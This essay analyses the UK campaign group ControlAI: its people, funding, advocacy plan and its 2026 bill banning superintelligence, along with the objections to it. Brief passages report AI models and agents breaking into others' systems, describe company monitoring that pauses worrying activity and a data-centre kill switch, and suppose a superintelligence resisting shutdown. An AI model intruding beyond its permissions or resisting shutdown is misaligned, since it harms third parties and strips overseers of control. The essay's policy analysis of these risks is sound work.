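Alfour is influential at ControlAI, though his position there is unclear. He calls himself the originator of the Direct Institutional Plan, co-wrote the $50 million proposal, and testified with Leahy to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025. But he is not on the team list and has no title in the proposal.

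Luciana Berger probably has no formal role at ControlAI. Ahmed wrote in July 2026 that she was "leading the charge" through ControlAI, but gave her no title, and the team list doesn't include her. She also wants more investment in British AI, which would be an odd aim for the head of ControlAI's UK work. She is most likely the campaign's most prominent supporter in parliament. If ControlAI paid her, she would have to declare it in the House of Lords register of interests.

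### Whether Leahy is a co-founder

Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* describes Leahy as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023 and rates this as confirmed with 95% confidence. The rating comes from a language model that compared the claim with a single text saying he had co-founded the group, so it shows only that someone had already written this. The month is also doubtful, because the campaign was already under way in October.

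ControlAI calls only Miotti its founder. Leahy was one of the people behind its first campaign, so he can reasonably be called a co-founder in the loose sense of someone who helped start the group, but there is no good evidence that he held the title formally. The best reading is that Miotti founded ControlAI with help from Leahy, who then advised it before joining the staff in 2026. The incorporation papers would show the company's first members and directors, but not whose idea the group was.

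### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective on his website that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI. He had been Conjecture's chief executive for about four years.

Conjecture's website still describes a dedicated team building its own language models, but the site is presumably out of date. Its newest article, from December 2024, is a roadmap for "Cognitive Software", a later name for the company's approach. Conjecture may still exist in law even though the project has ended, with its investors holding shares in whatever remains.

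Conjecture and ControlAI were close from the beginning, and the best evidence is the overlap in people. Miotti worked at both in the autumn of 2023, and Leahy, Alfour and Shimi all went on from Conjecture to work on ControlAI's plans. The overlap in ideas is nearly as well documented, since the call for a ban, the compute thresholds and the MAGIC proposal all appeared first under Conjecture's name.

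There is much less evidence about money. Conjecture may in effect have subsidised the first campaign by paying Miotti's salary, but no public document shows a payment between Conjecture and ControlAI, and none of the venture investors Conjecture named is among ControlAI's known backers. Both organisations worked in London, but that does not mean they shared an office. Longterm Wiki states that ControlAI "emerged from" Conjecture. That fairly describes the people and ideas, but it is only an assertion if it means that Conjecture set up and paid for the group.

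The closure at least reduces the conflict of interest over a compute cap, because ControlAI's leaders no longer run an AI company that a cap could protect from competition.

### Two legal forms

ControlAI is a British company limited by guarantee, so instead of shareholders it has members, who promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it is wound up with debts. It is not a registered charity, so its donors get no tax relief. It probably couldn't become one with its present aim, because a charity in England can't exist mainly to change the law.

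The company must file its directors' names and annual accounts on a public register. A small company can leave its income and spending out of the published accounts, and it need not name its donors. The filings therefore show the company's directors, assets and average number of employees, but not its donors.

Britain's official lobbying register adds little information about ControlAI because it covers consultants who lobby ministers for paying clients, not campaigners who speak for their own organisation. Ministers publish details of their meetings, but backbenchers generally don't have to, so ControlAI's own count is the main record of its briefings in parliament.

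In the US, a 501(c)(4) may lobby, and it may also take some part in elections as long as that isn't its main activity. It must file a yearly tax return, which anyone can ask to see. The public version shows its income, spending and leaders' pay, but not its donors' names. An organisation whose employees do enough federal lobbying must also report its lobbying spending every quarter.

Canada has stricter rules on meetings, requiring lobbyists to file monthly reports of many of their contacts with politicians. Miotti and colleagues say that their only employee there held more meetings with representatives in February than any other lobbyist or advocate, a claim that the reports make fairly easy to check.

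### Who gives the money

The only prominent name is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* lists him among the technology figures who backed the British campaign, but does not say whether he gave money. He is a plausible donor, since he has funded work on AI risk for years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI's partner on deepfakes.

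Tallinn would also be an awkward donor, because he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and ControlAI has criticised other rich donors for helping to create that company. He may well have changed his mind since, or have hoped to influence Anthropic from inside, but ControlAI's supporters would reasonably want to know whether he funds the group.

ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, carries endorsements from Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Neither endorsement mentions a donation. Longterm Wiki reported that the group was trying to raise £1 million around the start of 2026 and had disclosed no major funders, but much of that site is machine-written and the figure has no better source.

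ControlAI's annual budget is perhaps $2 million to $4 million, though this rough estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Fifteen employees at $150,000 each, including overheads, would cost about $2.3 million a year. ControlAI puts its current reach at around 200 million views, some of them unpaid. Buying all of them in a year at $9 per thousand, a typical price on YouTube, would have cost $1.8 million. $50 million would be at least twelve times the estimated budget.

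ControlAI has not published a list of its main donors or the amounts they gave. Nor has it said who funded its move in 2024 from short campaigns to long-term work on superintelligence. The law allows this, and donors can have good reasons for privacy, but Miotti and colleagues name openness as one of their principles. ControlAI's first campaign had already drawn complaints for hiding who was behind it. The group has also criticised Open Philanthropy for relying on insiders, though Open Philanthropy was more open about funding and published a database of its grants with names and amounts.

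### What $50 million would buy

Miotti and colleagues want enough people in several powerful countries to know about extinction risk that their governments feel pressure from every side to negotiate a ban. They think vague dislike of AI would produce only half-measures, so people need to know specifically about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI therefore briefs politicians and advertises to everyone else.

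| | Early 2026 | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing the US Congress | about 1 | about 18 | two or three times as many |
| Advertising team | not given | about 6, on $100,000–200,000 | about 20, on $200,000–400,000 |
| Views in the US | about 200 million | about 2 billion | far more |
| Email supporters | 180,000 | 2 million | not given |
| Authors' odds of a ban | not given | about 10% | about 30% |

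About six more people would focus on American state legislators. ControlAI would more than triple its British effort and match its current UK operation in every other G7 country and at the EU. A further $5 million would put one or two people in most of the remaining G20 countries. The money would also pay for lawyers to adapt draft laws to each country, for local volunteer groups, and for a small team to approach journalists, academics and religious leaders. The $50 million is a very rough estimate, given with a range of $30 million to $80 million.

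Advertising space would cost $16 million, enough to buy 700 million views at $23 per thousand or 5.3 billion at $3. Near the low end of that range, every American adult would see about three adverts, but the plan assumes that people must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. The campaign would therefore concentrate on perhaps 10% of adults, who would each see about 30 adverts. This is sensible advertising, but achieving the "pervasive" awareness that the plan's theory requires would take the larger budget.

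### Doubts about the odds and the growth

The proposal's first title promised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. One reader objected that the only support for this was a footnote in which the authors admitted that the odds were mostly gut feeling. The authors changed the title and explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. This is weak confirmation, since people who work together on a campaign are likely to be similarly optimistic about it.

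The footnote lists six barriers. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, get results at least as good as its lowest estimates, and show that the method works at this scale while continuing to raise money. The issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the US and in two or three other major countries. Governments have to understand the danger well enough to choose measures that work. Finally, the US and China have to join a ban, or the countries behind it have to be strong enough to deter those that stay out.

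If four of these barriers each have an 80% chance of being passed, and the two hardest, public prominence and the ban itself, have 50% each, the chance of passing all six is 0.8⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 10%. If the two hardest have 20% each, it falls to 1.6%. The 10% in the title thus requires even odds that extinction from AI becomes a leading political issue in several countries, and even odds that an effective global ban follows. Both seem generous. A donor who thinks extinction is likely might still pay for a 1.6% chance, but that is much less than the title offers. The budget is also yearly, and the work is expected to take "the next few years", so the total price would be a multiple of $50 million.

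Another reader asked whether the third, fourth and fifth people hired to brief Congress would do as well as the first. Miotti expected them to do at least as well. He said that his method doesn't depend on insiders with contacts, and that new staff start with a tested briefing and a list of politicians who have already signed. Results in Canada support his view. One employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers now back the campaign. In Britain, however, the number of supporters has grown slowly since December 2025.

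The American plan also looks optimistic given ControlAI's own record. In five months, roughly one employee briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. At that rate, 18 advocates would meet about 65 members a month and need a little over eight months to reach all 535, rather than the three to six months proposed. They could cover every office in under two months, but mostly by talking to staff. This assumes the remaining members are as willing to meet as the first 18, which is doubtful. Miotti and colleagues concede they don't know how often members will see them in person.

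They also argue that their campaign can be cheap because almost nobody wants to die, so it would not face the organised opposition that makes fights over abortion or marijuana so expensive. Asked about lobbying by AI companies, Miotti said he had already allowed for it in his estimate and expected it to grow whether or not ControlAI got the money. He cited nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund against AI regulation that was raising more than $125 million, partly from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Each sum is more than twice the budget he was asking for. Companies that don't want anyone to die can still oppose a ban if they think the danger is small or manageable. Their argument therefore works only once people agree about the risk, and the industry has the money to keep disputing that risk.

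A more basic objection was that warnings can backfire. Fear of AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a politician who learns how powerful superintelligence might be could decide to get it first. The group answered that entrepreneurs and researchers react by starting companies and doing research, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. It added that AI nobody can control gives nobody power. This is a good answer if politicians accept both claims in the briefing, that superintelligence would be powerful and that nobody could control it. Berger, for one, accepts the warning but still wants Britain to develop more AI.

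One reader thought that a mass movement should be funded by small monthly gifts, which would also give it democratic legitimacy. ControlAI was not set up to take them, and invited individual donors to get in touch only if they could give $100,000 or more. Small gifts would not have changed much at its present size. About 2% of its 180,000 subscribers act on a typical email, and if that share gave $10 a month, the group would receive roughly $430,000 a year. With the two million supporters it hopes for, the same rate would bring in $4.8 million a year, close to a tenth of the budget and probably more than it spends now.

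## The ban written as a bill in 2026

During its deepfake campaign ControlAI drafted a bill but, as far as is known, found no MP to introduce it. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the group's bill on superintelligence, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

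### A definition based on security

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published on the group's website, treats an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage UK security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill makes no comparison with human intelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons' report on the bill's introduction, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, quotes almost the same definition, so the website's text is probably a good guide to the rest of the bill as introduced.

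This avoids a problem with *A Narrow Path*, which would have left regulators to decide when a model had become smarter than people. A court would ask what a system could do to particular institutions. But the definition may not match what most people mean by superintelligence. It doesn't require a system to act on its own or to be good at more than one thing, so a powerful enough hacking program could qualify. In an essay for Persuasion, an online magazine, Miotti wrote that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Mythos, an Anthropic model, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If a model could do that to British intelligence, a prosecutor could argue that it was already a superintelligence, and that anyone who intentionally operated it in the UK was committing a crime. Miotti himself presents Mythos as a warning of something much worse.

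### What the bill restricts on the way there

Much of the bill deals with what it calls precursors, because a ban that applied only once a system met the definition of superintelligence might come too late.

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must list | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Large suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
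| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Prohibited |

A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", which means without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary could add to each list.

Unlike ControlAI's plans of 2023 and 2024, the bill sets no compute threshold, only a duty to keep records and report suspicious use. It therefore has no limit that would become less effective over time, but developers also have no limit to check before they start training.

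The Home Secretary would write the precautions for skills. They would have to include filtering the training data, making sure training doesn't reward the listed skills, and managing other abilities likely to carry over into them. The last requirement could apply broadly, since a model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too. To limit this, the bill requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. The Home Secretary must also explain to parliament why the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary, and must review that explanation at least every six months.

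### Crimes, penalties and enforcement

The main offence is to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or recklessly. Work designed to materially improve a listed skill counts as helping. Someone charged with the intentional offence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it followed a voluntary code, such as a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

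Recklessness would probably matter more in practice. If a company's work had materially improved a listed skill, the court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. A relevant breach of the official precautions would be enough to show this unless the company had evidence to the contrary.

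An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that is up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and equipment involved, and normally order their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research.

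The Home Secretary would enforce the law but could delegate this to another public body. Sobel had suggested the AI Security Institute as regulator in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The institute currently tests models only when companies agree, a weakness that Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Under the bill, inspectors could enter business premises, test any AI system there and forbid the company to watch. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule, and could renew the order.

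ControlAI's text contains some drafting slips. The clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which gives the Home Secretary a duty rather than creating an offence. Parliament could easily correct this, but a court might be unable to impose the fine under the current wording.

The bill applies only to activities where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the UK. It would therefore affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, much more than a company that did all its work in California. To reach developers abroad, the bill would require the Home Secretary to seek an agreement prohibiting superintelligence worldwide, hold at least one ministerial meeting on this every six months and report to parliament annually. It names the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and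 New Zealand, as governments to consult, but doesn't mention China. The government would also have to plan for the possibility that someone else builds a superintelligence and rehearse those plans every six months, much like the shutdown drills ControlAI proposed in 2023.

### A medical program and an automated researcher

A program that looks for tumours in hospital scans would remain legal. It probably counts as an AI system because its developers didn't specify all its responses in advance, but it can't defeat the police or the army and has none of the listed skills. At most, a large cloud company that supplied computing power for it would have to record the customer and the purpose.

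Drug design is harder to classify. A system that chose its own targets, designed molecules and ordered them from a laboratory might also be able to develop a chemical weapon, which would count as the skill of developing dangerous technology. Its developer would have to follow the precautions, and could be prosecuted for recklessness if the system became much better at designing poisons.

Suppose instead that a company in London told an AI to choose experiments, write the training code and build its own successor, while staff read the results afterwards. The AI might pose no threat to the army and so not meet the definition of superintelligence. The company would still break the law, because automated AI research is an accelerant. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives a reason for singling it out: dangerous abilities could improve so quickly that governments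 would not recognise a new threat in time to act.

The company could avoid the ban by having someone approve the AI's goals, designs and methods before each important stage, because the AI would then lack what the bill calls "material autonomy". This test is clearer than the rule in *A Narrow Path*, which depended on whether the AI's contribution was major or trivial, but it may be too easy to satisfy. For the listed skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research has no such wording, so an engineer who approved a hundred experiments with one click might keep the company within the law.

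The bill is stricter about chip design than the 2024 plan. Miotti said then that an AI model could help design chips. The bill treats designing AI chips as automated AI research if an AI system does it with material autonomy.

### The bill's progress

Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He presumably introduced the bill under the ten-minute rule, since MPs introduce most private member's bills without a speech. The rule gives the sponsor a few minutes to speak but doesn't guarantee time for later debates. Public reports show no further stage by early October 2026.

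The government had already rejected the bill when it was introduced. Figueiredo (2026) reported that day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers did not consider it the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without their support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness.

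ControlAI won some support for the bill in Parliament. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. They did so three days after a public warning by Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic saying that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone. That is fewer parliamentarians than had signed ControlAI's British statement, but this time they were asking for a ban.

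### Pacing or prohibition

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops the technology, and that governments cooperate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the companies would still be heading for superintelligence.

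Whether he is right depends on what safety research achieves in the extra time. If researchers needed five more years to learn how to control superintelligence, and it was three years away, halving the pace of development would give them six years. If they needed 20 years, or if control was impossible, the same slowdown would only postpone the disaster. So "nothing" is too strong unless safety research makes no useful progress. But a slower pace doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop if the research isn't finished, while a ban would at least make stopping the default.

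ControlAI also distrusts the people proposing to slow down. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and many news outlets called this a demand for a pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* correctly disputed that description. The group accused Anthropic and OpenAI of sounding worried to one audience and ambitious to another without committing to anything. It noted that both were still working on AI that improves AI, and that two years earlier Amodei had called a pause the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position".

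Part of ControlAI's evidence was unfair to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The group wrote that he had sidestepped the danger of losing control when CNN asked him about the risks. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, quoted the rest of his answer, which Clark had ended by asking how people could keep control over "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before.

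ControlAI also predicted in June that the companies would change little in practice, which turned out to be partly wrong. By their own accounts, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after both found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built something similar.

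These measures support pacing in one respect, because they show that a company can slow down without waiting for a treaty or a definition of superintelligence. Clark argued in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that the industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Altman gave a related reason in September, when he said that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. A slowdown would also let people keep the benefits of each new model while they learned from its failures.

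The two policies are compatible. MIRI is a research institute that wants a long moratorium, and its *Summary* (2026) argues that a short pause would give governments time to put the longer one in place. ControlAI could have welcomed pacing as a first step on the same grounds, but it has good reason to ask for more because the companies chose when their August pauses began and ended. The same article in Common Dreams says that OpenAI and Anthropic now endorse the idea of a government mechanism to slow the industry. A mechanism with legal force would address much of the complaint about vague promises, but superintelligence would still be legal.

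### Objections to a ban

One objection to the bill is that nobody can define superintelligence before it exists. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, gave a mild version of this view in December 2025. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. ControlAI's bill is in effect its reply to the objection. It defines superintelligence by the danger it poses and restricts abilities that inspectors could test for before then.

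Supporters of a limit also have a British precedent in the Warnock rule, which forbids researchers to keep a human embryo developing in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The example came up in a Lords debate on a moratorium, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Parliament adopted the 14-day limit long before anyone could reach it, so laws can anticipate a technology. But days are easy to count, and nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI is to defeating the police. ControlAI's definitions have also varied. In 2025 it described superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined, while Miotti's September article called it "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity. A court would apply only the words of the law, but an MP might reasonably ask which of these the law was meant to stop.

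**A ban would be hard to verify.** Anthropic wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Futurism reported. Miotti argues in Persuasion, as he did in 2024, that governments can trace the chips and the data centres, but he now gives examples. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia in the US designs most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images.

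This is persuasive about finding the buildings, but a satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would still have to get inside. Automated AI research would be even harder to detect, because some of it consists of writing and testing software. Miotti also concedes that within a few years building superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. He treats this as a reason to act quickly, which is fair, but it also means that a ban enforced by monitoring chips and data centres might not last. He has not explained what would replace that monitoring.

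**Rivals might ignore a ban.** In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that a global pause deserves to be taken seriously but is "structurally unlikely" to happen. Such a pause would be less demanding than ControlAI's permanent legal ban. Anthropic similarly said that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

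Miotti proposes bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and the West's control of chips. He wrote in September that this "does not mean a global regulator" but a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it. This differs considerably from the plans of 2023 and 2024, which relied on international agencies. The new approach may be easier to achieve, since a few governments could start without everyone else. Browne argues for such a coalition on the grounds that no state benefits if anybody builds something that no state can control.

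The first difficulty is the US, which has the leading companies and much of the leverage over chips. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that President Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Britain could ban superintelligence alone, but it doesn't control the supply of chips and could do little to deter the US or China. The bill's main effect abroad would therefore be to set an example. Sobel also wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to put AI safety on the agenda, where other countries would hear its case but wouldn't have to act on it.

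**People would lose the benefits.** Clark told CNN that self-improving AI could provide creative "co-scientists" to advance medicine, biology and robotics, and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI might bring a "new renaissance of creativity and discovery". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that the catastrophe that campaigners warned of in 2023 hasn't happened. If the danger is imaginary, a ban would give up these benefits and prevent no harm. But the warnings were about systems more capable than any that exist now, so three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the warnings were wrong.

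ControlAI replies that a ban would not restrict useful AI. MIRI expects that specialised systems could still be used for biology and medicine during a long moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. These assurances are convincing for the tumour program.

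They are much less so for the kind of AI Clark described, which would plan and carry out research by itself. The bill would prohibit that work if the subject were AI, and would restrict it if the system's skill in biology could also help it to make weapons. Miotti also says that AI is vital for defence, but the bill would apply to the government too. Its list of dangerous technologies includes robotic and uncrewed systems that can cause physical harm, so a military project to train an AI that designed drones independently could break the law. ControlAI may think these losses are worth accepting to prevent extinction. If so, it would be more accurate to say that the ban would allow most AI but prevent some valuable research.

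### Whether there is still one demand

ControlAI has kept its main aim but now asks for other measures too. Before the September bill, it worked with Sobel on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and more than ten MPs supported the amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a power for a minister to shut down UK data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence differently from the September bill, as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Because this definition requires autonomy, the hacking program that might fall under the September bill would not qualify if people directed it.

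Miotti has since published *Stopgap Measures to Address Immediate AI Security Threats*, which appears in his list of posts between the announcements of the British bill and the first American one. As the title indicates, the measures are temporary and address present dangers, so they supplement the demand for a ban. In 2025, ControlAI criticised others for plans that dealt with only part of the problem.

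Even with these additions, ControlAI asks for less than some of its allies. The bill by Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI development in the US until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. Miotti has welcomed that bill, but he says ControlAI's own American draft would let other AI development continue.

One practical argument for stopgaps is that the ban is unlikely to pass soon and the hacking incidents of 2026 have already happened. A power to shut down data centres could limit an attack by today's systems, but it would be much less reliable against the superintelligence that Sobel described to the Commons, which could copy itself and resist being switched off. ControlAI had earlier worried that ministers would settle for RSPs as a partial measure. They could do the same with a kill switch, particularly as the government has rejected the ban and is looking for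 something narrower.
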